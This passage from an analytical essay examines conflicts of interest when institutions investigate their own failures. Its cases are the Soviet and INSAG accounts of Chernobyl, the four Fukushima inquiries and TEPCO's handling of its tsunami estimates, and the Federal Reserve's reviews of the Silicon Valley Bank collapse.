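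The charge about the printout was perhaps the most damaging, because it meant that the staff had seen a clear warning and ignored it. According to the Soviet commission, nobody in the control room had the calculated margin. The plant's computer had saved the raw data on tape, and specialists at another power station worked out the figure after the accident. The control room had no continuous display of the margin, and the computer took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The staff knew the limit of 15 as a rule for keeping power evenly spread through the core, but nobody had told them that the margin also determined whether a shutdown would work.

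The commission also found that the reactor's design broke nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations in force when the authorities approved it. One of those articles required the designers to list any departures from the regulations, and they had listed none. The Vienna account omitted the designers' violations, although it listed the staff's.

INSAG did not retract its first report, and it still criticised the staff. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think, which INSAG-7 described as the most reprehensible of their actions. They had also raised so many rods that the emergency protection would have been compromised even with a sound rod design. They may have had permission to turn off the cooling system, but they then ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours without it, which INSAG took as a sign of a poor attitude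 to safety.

### Who supplied the first account

The document the experts received in Vienna came from the Soviet State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy and followed the findings of a government commission. Several of the institutions behind those findings had a stake in them. The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery was responsible for the reactor design. The Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology had designed the reactor, and the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy was its scientific manager. The safety regulator, which was a division of that ministry until 1984, had approved Unit 4's safety report in 1975. The plant belonged to the Ministry of Power.

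The designers had been warned more than once. In 1975 an accident at Leningrad, the first plant with this type of reactor, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but a commission set up by the design ministry recommended work on a faster shutdown system. The staff at Chernobyl never learned the real causes. In late 1983, engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found in tests that inserting the control rods could add reactivity. Engineers starting up Chernobyl Unit 4 found the same effect that winter.

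In 1984, the chief designer told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many control rods staff could fully withdraw. The operating procedures never included the limit, and nobody explained the danger to the control-room staff. INSAG reported a widespread view that the conditions for a positive scram would never arise.

On 1 May 1986, days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to its director, A. P. Aleksandrov, correctly blaming the control rods and the void coefficient. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. At the end of May, eight experts from the Ministry of Power submitted an addendum to the official investigation that also listed the rod design among the causes. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of the council that coordinated nuclear science. According to the commission of 1991, the council reduced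 all the causes to staff errors and so prepared the way for the one-sided account given in Vienna. Aleksandrov thus chaired the body that decided whether the design was at fault while directing an institute responsible for that design.

A. A. Abagyan, who had signed the May addendum blaming the control rods, was at the Vienna meeting that August as an associated expert of INSAG. INSAG later acknowledged that its first report would have been different if the meeting's participants had heard about the rods.

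### How much a conflict of interest explains

A conflict of interest is a plausible explanation for much of the revision, because much of it needed no new science. Five of the eight charges against the staff depended at least partly on rulebooks that existed before the explosion, so anyone with the plant's procedures could have corrected those charges in Vienna. The rod fault was in Soviet files by 1983. Even the margin of 8 rods must have been available by August 1986, because INSAG-1 already described it as half the permitted minimum.

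The Kurchatov Institute's analysis shows the slant. In 1986 the institute tested 13 possible scenarios against the recorded data, and only the one involving the rods fitted. Its report, approved after the Vienna presentation, included this evidence but still called the staff's violations the primary cause, so its main conclusion went no further than the immediate cause.

Soviet secrecy certainly played a part, but it alone does not explain very well what the delegation left out. The delegation disclosed the positive void coefficient, the positions of the rods and the course of the power surge, but not a fault that its own institutes had known about and failed to fix. The omission would also have suited the Soviet government, which had 14 other RBMK reactors to defend. This was a conflict of interest too, though not one confined to the designers. The documents do not show how much each motive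 contributed.

Other parts of the revision depended on evidence that nobody had in 1986. Three-dimensional computer models of the reactor were only just becoming available, and without them it was hard to judge how strong the rod effect had been. Political change also contributed to INSAG's later criticism of the whole Soviet regulatory system, since a Soviet state committee had by then commissioned an openly critical report. Volkov worked for one of the institutes at fault and still blamed the design, which a conflict of interest cannot explain. The conflict seems to have affected what the institutions chose to report more than what their experts knew.

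The later evidence also came from interested parties. The Ministry of Power, which ran the plant, stood to gain if the design was to blame. The 1991 commission, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, worked for the safety regulator, although it criticised the regulatory authorities for being as lax as the designers. Computer modelling did not settle the dispute. In 1990 the design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, so something else must have contributed, but a study involving the institute for nuclear plant operation found that they could have. The Kurchatov Institute took part in that second study, so the experts were not split strictly by interest. But a 20% change in the assumed starting conditions could double the calculated power after six and a half seconds, so the choice of assumptions could favour a preferred answer.

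Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had overseen the test and gone to prison for it, thought the revision had not gone far enough. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) argued that the group had repeated an error about the cooling water's temperature that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987. He had an obvious interest in clearing the staff, but he could still be right about the water. INSAG had already cited a private communication from him on the fall in power.

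INSAG also had a stake in the 1992 review, because it was reviewing its own mistake. It admitted fairly candidly that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not looked for others. But it described the result as a shift in the "balance" of its judgement, which was a mild description given that it had wrongly accused the staff of breaking several rules.

### What an outsider could have checked

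INSAG did warn in 1986 that its report was unlikely to be right in every detail, and it had only a week. It also identified some of the design problem itself. It criticised the slow shutdown system, and its first recommendation was that nuclear plants should be as invulnerable as possible to staff error. Its members had no obvious reason to protect Soviet designers, but they had no source other than the Soviets for most of the facts.

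INSAG could have asked for more documents, though. The supposed ban on running below 700 megawatts came from oral statements by Soviet experts, and a request for the written rule would have shown that there wasn't one. The planned repairs also contained a clue to the flaw in the control rods. The Soviet delegation said that new limit switches would keep every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. INSAG thought this was meant to preserve the reactivity margin and reduce the void coefficient. But 1.2 metres is almost exactly the length of the water column beneath the graphite, so the change would also remove most of the positive scram effect.

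Some foreign analysts, working from the data released in Vienna, could not reproduce the published power surge with the void effect alone, so they looked for a second mechanism and identified the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, at another IAEA conference in Vienna. The analysts could not have learned from the published data that Soviet engineers had measured this effect in 1983.

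## Fukushima: four inquiries into one accident

INSAG wrote its first Chernobyl report in a week, based on one government's account. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, four bodies, including the company that ran the plant, each spent months investigating. Readers can therefore compare the operator's judgements with those of several outsiders.

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi, a coastal plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off power from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and electrical panels. The plant lost its cooling, fuel melted in all three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. More than 110,000 residents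 evacuated.

### A safety agency inside the ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and its officials built their careers in that ministry. An official who ordered a costly repair could expect to work a few years later with the people who wanted the reactor running. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check NISA's work, but it was a small advisory body that could not give orders to power companies.

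NISA and the commission both had earlier decisions to defend after the accident. NISA had accepted TEPCO's tsunami estimate for the plant in 2002. The commission had decided that there was no need to consider a long loss of power. Hatamura (2012) recalled that decision in *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura*, when presenting the government committee's findings. NISA also conducted its own review of the accident and made 30 recommendations.

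The United States had broken up a similar arrangement in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over research and development. Congress also separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation that year, but it did not create a similar independent board to investigate reactor accidents. The NRC still investigates events to which its own rules or inspections may have contributed.

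The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, argues in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* that if the officials who made a poor decision are now senior managers, investigators are likely to find it "very hard, bordering on impossible" to criticise them. The article cites no case in which this happened, and it credits the NRC with two advantages over the NTSB: the NRC can order a repair instead of recommending one, and it keeps industry representatives out of its analysis. The group proposes that an existing advisory committee, independent of the NRC's staff, review each investigation report. This would add little work, since there are only six to ten reports a year.

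### Who ran the four inquiries

The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a think tank, published the first report on 28 February 2012. Koichi Kitazawa, a former head of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, led the six-month inquiry, according to the *Foreword* to its ten-year follow-up (Funabashi, 2026). The inquiry had no legal powers, and TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed.

A committee of TEPCO executives conducted the company's own inquiry. According to TEPCO's *Internal Investigative Report on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, the company also appointed a panel of outside academics and lawyers to comment on the committee's work. The panel could advise but did not control the investigation. Its tsunami expert, Nobuo Shuto, had chaired the engineering group whose method TEPCO had used to estimate tsunami heights, so he too had some stake in the inquiry's findings.

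Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) by law. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. Its findings appear in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan).

The Cabinet set up the fourth inquiry in May 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor who studied how things fail. Prime Minister Naoto Kan, who named its members, asked them to be independent of the nuclear administration, be open about their findings, and look beyond the technology, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, an article comparing the four reports. Kan had also directed the government's response to the accident, so the members he chose would have to judge his actions. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at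 the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Introduction* records that ministry officials staffed its secretariat, assisted by eight outside experts.

| | Private inquiry | TEPCO | NAIIC | Government committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | A think tank | The company | The Diet | The prime minister |
| Power to obtain evidence | None | Access to its own staff and files | Could demand documents and ask the Diet to use its powers of compulsion | Relied on consent |
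| Staff | About 30 academics, lawyers and journalists | TEPCO employees | Its own secretariat, answerable to the Diet | Ministry officials and eight experts |
| People interviewed | About 300 | About 600 | 1,167 | 772 |
| Final report | February 2012 | June 2012 | July 2012 | July 2012 |

The interview counts are a poor measure of depth. The government committee spent 1,479 hours on its interviews, or almost two hours per person, while NAIIC reported about 900 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per person.

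The sponsors distrusted one another, and each had some reason to. The government committee depended on officials who would return to their ministries. The parties in the Diet had made nuclear policy for decades. An inquiry without the power to compel testimony could learn only what people chose to tell it. All four inquiries had conflicts of interest, but those conflicts favored different conclusions, which makes any agreement between them more convincing.

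### Was the tsunami foreseeable?

In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (June 2012), TEPCO said it had kept its tsunami estimates up to date but "could not imagine" a wave so far above them. It conceded that the estimate had been "insufficient in the end" and called poor preparation for a tsunami the root cause of the accident.

TEPCO's tsunami estimates had been too low. When the company applied to build the plant in 1966, it assumed a highest sea level of 3.1 metres, taken from the tsunami after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and lifted some pumps by 20 centimetres. A recalculation in 2009 gave 6.1 metres. Units 1 to 4, which included the three reactors that melted down, stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level. In 2011 the water there reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres.

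But TEPCO had another estimate from 2008, when an engineering firm working for it calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The firm applied the view of the government's earthquake research headquarters, which had warned in July 2002 that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The engineering society's method assumed that none would occur there. A 15.7-metre tsunami would have put almost six metres of water over ground that the 2011 tsunami covered with as much as 5.5 metres.

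The summary of TEPCO's report mentions these trial calculations without giving a height. Its table of past estimates ranges from 3.1 to 6.1 metres and omits the 15.7-metre result. Nothing in the table is false, but a reader could conclude that no calculation had ever shown the site flooding.

A plant owner doesn't need to predict the exact earthquake to know that water above ten metres would reach the generators. Still, TEPCO had a serious argument for setting the figure aside. The government's warning did not specify the size and shape of the undersea movement, so the engineers had borrowed a model from another stretch of the trench. Managers thought the existing method was already cautious and asked the engineering society to study the question. The 2011 earthquake also broke a much larger area than the headquarters had described, so strictly speaking nobody had predicted it.

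The outside inquiries were more critical. NAIIC concluded that the direct causes were "all foreseeable" before March 2011, and that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut all power. Hatamura was milder, telling reporters that awareness of the danger had been growing gradually but that it seemed "no one paid attention to this".

### TEPCO changes its account

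On 12 October 2012, less than four months after its own report, TEPCO changed its position. A task force led by its president asked whether the company could have taken the necessary measures based on the tsunami estimates it already had. TEPCO (2012) told its new monitoring committee that "it was possible to take action" by planning for the failure of the first line of defence.

The company also admitted it had feared that disclosing its tsunami studies would force it to shut the plant immediately. It had also worried that better protection against severe accidents might bring lawsuits, alarm local residents and help anti-nuclear campaigners. Its risk management committee had discussed tsunamis only as a threat to its licence. In December, TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) put the 15.7-metre figure in the official chronology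 and said that the company had regarded the regulator's possible demands as a risk in themselves.

This reversal came after a change in who ran TEPCO, not a new discovery about the sea. The company had held the 2008 calculation all along. By then the government owned most of TEPCO's capital, new managers were in place, and outsiders were monitoring the reforms. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of the ten-year follow-up, traces the fuller admission to Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer who returned from the electric vehicle department after the accident. Anegawa thought TEPCO would never run a reactor again if its remorse went no further than the June report. The corporate affairs and planning departments resisted, because admitting that the disaster was partly man-made would "sell out" former executives who might face lawsuits.

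So TEPCO had a conflict of interest in both the June report and the October statement. The report protected the old management, while the statement helped TEPCO, which wanted to restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. That is a reason to read the statement carefully but not to dismiss it, because the motives it listed were embarrassing and closely matched those NAIIC had described in July.

### What all four inquiries missed

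TEPCO's confession was also incomplete. Okuyama used court records to trace how the company handled the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. TEPCO's tsunami engineers took it seriously and began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, later told prosecutors that protection against such a wave had seemed unrealistic. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old estimate until the engineering society had finished its research.

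Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart" at that meeting. His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto had no technical grounds for rejecting the government's warning and expected the research to confirm that the plant needed protection. Another manager thought Muto was buying time. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team drawn from several departments, and their superiors turned that down too.

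Prosecutors learned these details in 2012 and 2013, but the public first heard them when engineers testified between 2017 and 2019. According to Okuyama, neither the accident reports nor TEPCO's reform plan described them. Hatamura's claim that "no one paid attention" was wrong, because several people had paid attention and their managers had overruled them.

This failure counts against the outside inquiries as much as against TEPCO. They knew about the calculation and the decision to refer it elsewhere, but not that the company's specialists had already judged protection necessary. Lack of independence doesn't seem to explain why NAIIC, at least, missed this. Prosecutors could seize files and question witnesses one by one about a single meeting, while the inquiries had about a year to cover subjects ranging from reactor physics to hospital evacuations.

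Courts have since taken a narrower view of foreseeability than NAIIC did. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another former executive, on charges of professional negligence. That June the Tokyo High Court overturned a judgment that had ordered former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court had ruled that the state was not liable, partly because a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. These rulings on the legal liability of particular people and the state don't show that TEPCO prepared sensibly, because a company could have moved some generators uphill without being certain about the tsunami.

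### Did the earthquake damage the reactors?

If the tsunami alone had disabled the safety equipment, other operators could respond with seawalls and watertight doors, but if the shaking had disabled it first, the safety of every reactor built to similar standards was in doubt. TEPCO and NISA both had good reason to prefer the tsunami explanation.

TEPCO reported no confirmed earthquake damage to major safety equipment. It relied on instrument readings from before the tsunami, computer models that used the recorded shaking, and visual checks. Radiation and contaminated water still kept staff away from much of the equipment in the reactor buildings, so the visual checks covered little of the most important equipment. The government committee accepted that the tsunami had been decisive but wanted the investigation of the damage to continue.

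NAIIC disagreed and accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami too quickly. It thought the earthquake might have opened a small leak in the cooling pipes of Unit 1, and that a generator there might have failed before the water reached it. The commission presented the leak only as a possibility, but some news coverage reported it as a finding.

NAIIC's members were independent of TEPCO, but some already had views on the danger earthquakes posed to nuclear plants. Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist, had warned since the 1990s that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. Mitsuhiko Tanaka, a science journalist who had once designed reactor vessels, had argued in print in 2011 that the shaking might have broken pipes in Unit 1. Their knowledge was a good reason to appoint them, but both stood to gain in reputation if the earthquake turned out to be responsible.

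The commission planned to inspect the equipment itself, but dropped the plan after a TEPCO official told Tanaka in February 2012 that the inside of the Unit 1 building was completely dark. In fact, the building had lighting, and daylight came through its new cover. TEPCO apologised in 2013 after a newspaper revealed the error. The company then chose its own investigators again, appointing a panel of lawyers who concluded that the official had been mistaken and had not lied.

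Inspectors from Japan's new nuclear regulator did enter the building. Their 2014 analysis found that the tsunami had knocked out the Unit 1 generators, and that the water workers had seen on an upper floor after the earthquake probably came from the spent fuel pool, not a broken cooling pipe. The readings didn't fit a significant leak either. The IAEA's 2015 report also found no indication that the shaking had affected the plant's main safety features.

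Neither the regulator nor the IAEA was entirely disinterested, since the regulator was deciding which other reactors could restart and the IAEA promotes nuclear power. But they had evidence from inside the building that NAIIC, the parliamentary commission, lacked, and their explanation fits that evidence better. NAIIC's suspicion was probably wrong, and TEPCO was probably right on this question even though it had the clearest conflict of interest.

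### Who was responsible?

NAIIC called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. NISA depended on power companies that knew more about their reactors than it did, and the companies used that advantage to delay or weaken new rules. The companies had little need for bribes because the ministry also wanted the reactors running.

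The private inquiry traced a similar problem to the division of labour between state and industry. The state set nuclear policy and private companies carried it out, so the companies could say they had met the government's standards, while the government could blame the companies. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded in its *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) that both TEPCO and NISA had prepared inadequately. The committee had decided at the outset not to pursue individual responsibility, much as ICAO's rules require in aviation. In its June report, TEPCO accepted that its preparations had failed but said the government shared the blame for the confused emergency response.

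All three outside inquiries found serious faults in both the regulator and the operator. They differed mostly in emphasis, and TEPCO's report was the outlier until October.

Kurokawa complicated NAIIC's conclusion in a message that opened the English version of its report. He called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed cultural habits including "our reflexive obedience" and "our reluctance to question authority". He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The message did not appear in the Japanese version.

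Critics objected strongly, and the political scientist Gerald Curtis argued that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to answer for it. The objection is persuasive because the rest of NAIIC's report identified particular institutions with particular incentives, which legislators can change more easily than a national character. The court testimony also counts against Kurokawa, since Takao's group did question authority twice, and a management decision stopped them.

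### The regulator created in 2012

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry rather than the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to posts that involve promoting nuclear power. The Cabinet must also tell the Diet every year what it has done in response to NAIIC's report, as the Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident* sets out.

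The authority has shown that it can rule against the industry. It barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor at Tsuruga.

A change that took full effect in June 2025 points the other way. After Fukushima, the reactor safety law limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. The government moved that limit into electricity law, so the industry ministry now approves extensions and can exclude years a reactor spent offline from the count. Some reactors will be able to run for more than 60 years after they first started. The authority regards a reactor's lifespan as a policy choice and still checks ageing reactors at least once a decade. That division of work is defensible, but the authority's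 staff had discussed the change privately with ministry officials in 2022, before the commissioners took it up. One commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against it because he saw no new scientific or safety reason for it.

In January 2026 the authority halted its review of two reactors at Hamaoka after their owner, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly. The authority acted firmly, but it had learned of the problem from an outside tip, not from its own review. *Conclusion* (2026), by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, draws partly on interviews from 2019 and describes a related weakness as "homework style" regulation: the regulator sets demanding requirements, and operators treat meeting them as proof that a plant is safe. Separating the authority from the ministry doesn't end that habit. It also leaves the authority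 in the same position as the NRC, because after another accident it would be investigating a plant it had approved.

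## Silicon Valley Bank: the Federal Reserve reviews its own supervision

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a large bank that the US Federal Reserve supervised, collapsed in two days. This put the Fed in a similar position to Japan's nuclear regulator.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mostly from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. Rates then rose from 0.25% to 4.5% during 2022. By the end of that year SVB had unrealised losses of about $17.7 billion on its securities, more than its $15.5 billion of capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers who doubted the bank had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss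 of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

The Fed was SVB's main federal supervisor. Its Board of Governors in Washington sets rules for banks and delegates most of the examining to twelve regional Reserve Banks. The San Francisco Reserve Bank examined SVB. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its management, its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and several other areas. When they find a weakness, they can tell the bank to fix it, lower its rating or start an enforcement action. SVB had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had evidently found many problems, and any reviewer would have to explain why their findings led to so little action.

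### The Fed's own review

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review on 13 March, three days after the failure. The reviewers were Fed staff who had not directly supervised SVB (Federal Reserve, 2023, preface). They could read the whole supervisory record and internal messages, and they interviewed colleagues. They published on 28 April, less than seven weeks later, and warned that a longer study might reach different conclusions. The Board also released many examination documents that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders could check some of the work.

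The reviewers listed mismanagement first among the causes of SVB's failure. Managers had removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. When the bank breached its own limits on interest rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

The Federal Reserve reviewers also criticized their own institution, calling its whole approach to supervising SVB "too deliberative". Examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 while repeatedly noting weak risk management. The Fed had cut its scheduled supervision hours for SVB by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, even though the bank was growing fast. The pandemic was part of the reason for the cut. Examiners first downgraded the bank in August 2022. Staff then worked for more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement, but SVB failed before they delivered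 it.

Their last main conclusion was about policy. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which stricter standards automatically apply to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply them from $100 billion. That July the Fed raised its own threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. In October 2019 it adopted the *tailoring rule*, which also eased the standards for banks of SVB's size once they crossed the threshold. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had led the Fed's changes. The reviewers calculated that under the older rules SVB would have had about 9% less in easily sold assets than it needed in December 2022.

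Staff also told the reviewers about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before acting. No written policy required this, and the reviewers admitted that its effect on SVB was hard to judge. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank regulation blogger bankregblog thought these conclusions were the most interesting and "also the most nebulous".

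### Congress's auditors and the inspector general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own review on the same day. GAO supervises no banks and had approved nothing at SVB, so it was much more of an outsider than Barr's team. *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) covered both SVB and Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, and concluded that the supervisors had identified problems but had not escalated their response in time.

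This agreement is less useful than it looks. GAO's auditors, who started on 21 March, had even less time than Barr's team and much more to cover, including the government's emergency rescue of depositors. They did not ask for examiners' detailed working papers or check whether examiners had followed their own procedures. GAO also had a small stake in the findings, because regulators had not adopted the triggers for earlier action that it had recommended they consider in 2011. A fuller GAO report in March 2024 returned to escalation and found, according to Banking Dive, that the Fed's lack of an enforceable rule on bank governance may have added to the delays.

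The third review came from the Fed's *inspector general*. Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies, where they conduct audits, investigate misconduct and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The president appoints those at the big departments, subject to Senate confirmation. At the Fed, the chair of the Board appoints the inspector general, and only a two-thirds vote of the Board can remove them. The inspector general therefore has considerable functional independence but is still chosen by the institution they oversee. In March 2023 senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, introduced a bill to have the president appoint the Fed's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation, but it expired with that Congress.

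Their bill would have removed one conflict of interest but risked creating another, because it would have let the president dismiss the Fed's inspector general, as President Trump did with about 17 inspectors general at other agencies in January 2025. The Fed's inspector general might then have been freer to criticise the Fed's chair but less free to criticise the president's allies on the Board.

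The law requires the inspector general to review any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, and SVB's was expected to cost about $16 billion. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) came out that September, about five months after the first two reviews, and explained much more clearly how the delay happened.

One mundane part of the explanation is that staff planned examinations using a scoring model the Fed had developed for small community banks. SVB eventually failed in a liquidity crisis, but the recommended time for examining liquidity was 50 hours in each of 2019 and 2020, compared with 3,920 hours for loan quality in 2019. The San Francisco Fed spent more hours in total than recommended, but one person there still called the recommendations "a detrimental handcuff". During the pandemic, Fed officials classed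 SVB as low risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and cancelled five examinations.

Other delays were deliberate. In the supervisory round that began in September 2021, examiners proposed downgrading SVB's liquidity rating and discussed downgrading its management rating. Officials from San Francisco and Washington postponed the ratings for six months to collect more evidence, partly because other examiners had given the bank good ratings only four months earlier. In its summary, Barr's team had called the postponement a "waiver" to delay the ratings. The inspector general's staff called it a missed opportunity, one of several going back to 2019.

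By June 2022, the Board's own surveillance staff had named SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses. Two months later, examiners wrote to the bank that its large holdings of cash and bonds, mostly government-backed, offset some of the risk from its rapid growth. The bonds were safe from default, but rising interest rates could still reduce their value.

| | Fed's own review | GAO, April 2023 | Inspector general |
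|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory delay | Staff kept collecting evidence and waited for consensus | Supervisors did not escalate in time | Examiners missed several chances to downgrade the bank |
| Individual accountability | No evidence of unethical behaviour; criticised judgements without naming who made them | Did not test whether examiners followed procedures | Stated that the review had no investigatory purpose |
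| Role of policy since 2018 | One of four main causes of the failure | Not among the causes in the auditors' summary | One of four reasons why supervision did not keep up with SVB's growth |

The three reviews agree about the delay, so this case is not a good example of a self-investigation that hid the agency's failings. But none of them held any particular official responsible, although the inspector general's staff had traced several of the decisions to particular meetings. In March 2026, Warren and Representative Maxine Waters wrote that the Fed had "still not exercised its authorities" to hold the bank's executives accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Queried Over SVB Executives Probe by Sen. Warren* (2026).

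### The objections of 2023

In June 2023 Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected that Barr's review was "the product of one board member" and that the other governors had not reviewed it before publication (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). That October, she again called for an independent third-party review. She argued that the Fed's internal reviews had not reached "entirely consistent conclusions" and that the Fed needed better data before it wrote new rules (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response*, 2023).

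Involving the other five governors in writing the review would have brought in other views, but two of them, Bowman and the chair, Jerome Powell, had voted for the tailoring rule in 2019. A draft that needed their approval might well have been less critical of policy.

The short timetable was a weakness, as the reviewers admitted. The scope was also too narrow, because the review stopped at 8 March, before the run and the rescue, and the reviewers interviewed Fed staff but did not get the bank's side. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the review did not mention this, and he criticized the omission in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Directors like Becker are not supposed to have any part in supervision,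 and nobody has shown that he influenced it. But a reader told that there was "no evidence of unethical behavior" would probably have wanted to know about his board seat.

The best reply to all this is that the Fed publicly condemned itself, and such an admission is more credible than a report that found no fault. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* called the result "a damning assessment of its own oversight". Even *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the think tank American Action Forum, accepted the finding of weak supervision, though it rejected the conclusions about deregulation. Barr's team also faced outside scrutiny, since the inspector general was bound to go through the same files within months, and that must have made leaving things out less attractive.

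However, Barr took office in July 2022, less than eight months before the failure, so he had not been in charge for most of the period he was criticising. His team's criticism of slow enforcement in late 2022 and early 2023 deserves the most credit, because it concerned his own time in office. Blaming the changes of 2018 and 2019 did him no harm, since they were his predecessor's policy and the criticism supported the tougher rules he wanted.

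The American Action Forum argued that the rules in place before deregulation would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and the figures give it some support. The older rules would have taken $1.9 billion off SVB's reported capital by counting losses on bonds it was willing to sell, but not the $15.2 billion of losses on bonds it had classed as held to maturity. Michael Barr's review team at the Federal Reserve also conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. But the think tank went too far in calling deregulation "largely unrelated" to the failure. Under the older rules, a bank short of liquid assets would have had to address the shortfall, and three more years of closer supervision would have given examiners time to insist on it.

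### An outside firm

Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, after promising at her confirmation hearing to commission an independent review. On 20 March 2026 she announced on Fox Business that the Fed had hired an outside reviewer (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, Reuters). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the hire in January. The reviewer was Starling Trust Sciences, a firm that applies behavioural science to companies and sells risk-management software. Stephen Scott, a financial investigator, founded it in 2014.

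In a short published statement of the terms, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve said the effort "is not about assigning blame" and that its purpose is to identify the shortcomings in supervision that kept the Fed from acting promptly. This is narrower than Barr's request, which explicitly included the regulations that applied to SVB. Starling could still discuss the rules, but its client had not asked whether the tailoring rule was a mistake. That client was the Fed's Supervision and Regulation division, whose own work was under review.

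Starling cannot compel anyone to speak. Bowman told Congress in June that several people from the Fed had declined interviews, and Scott put the number at "more than one, less than 10", all of them former employees. Their refusal matters because former employees can often speak most freely about an agency. Several of SVB's independent directors did talk to Scott, giving Starling their account, which Barr's team had not collected.

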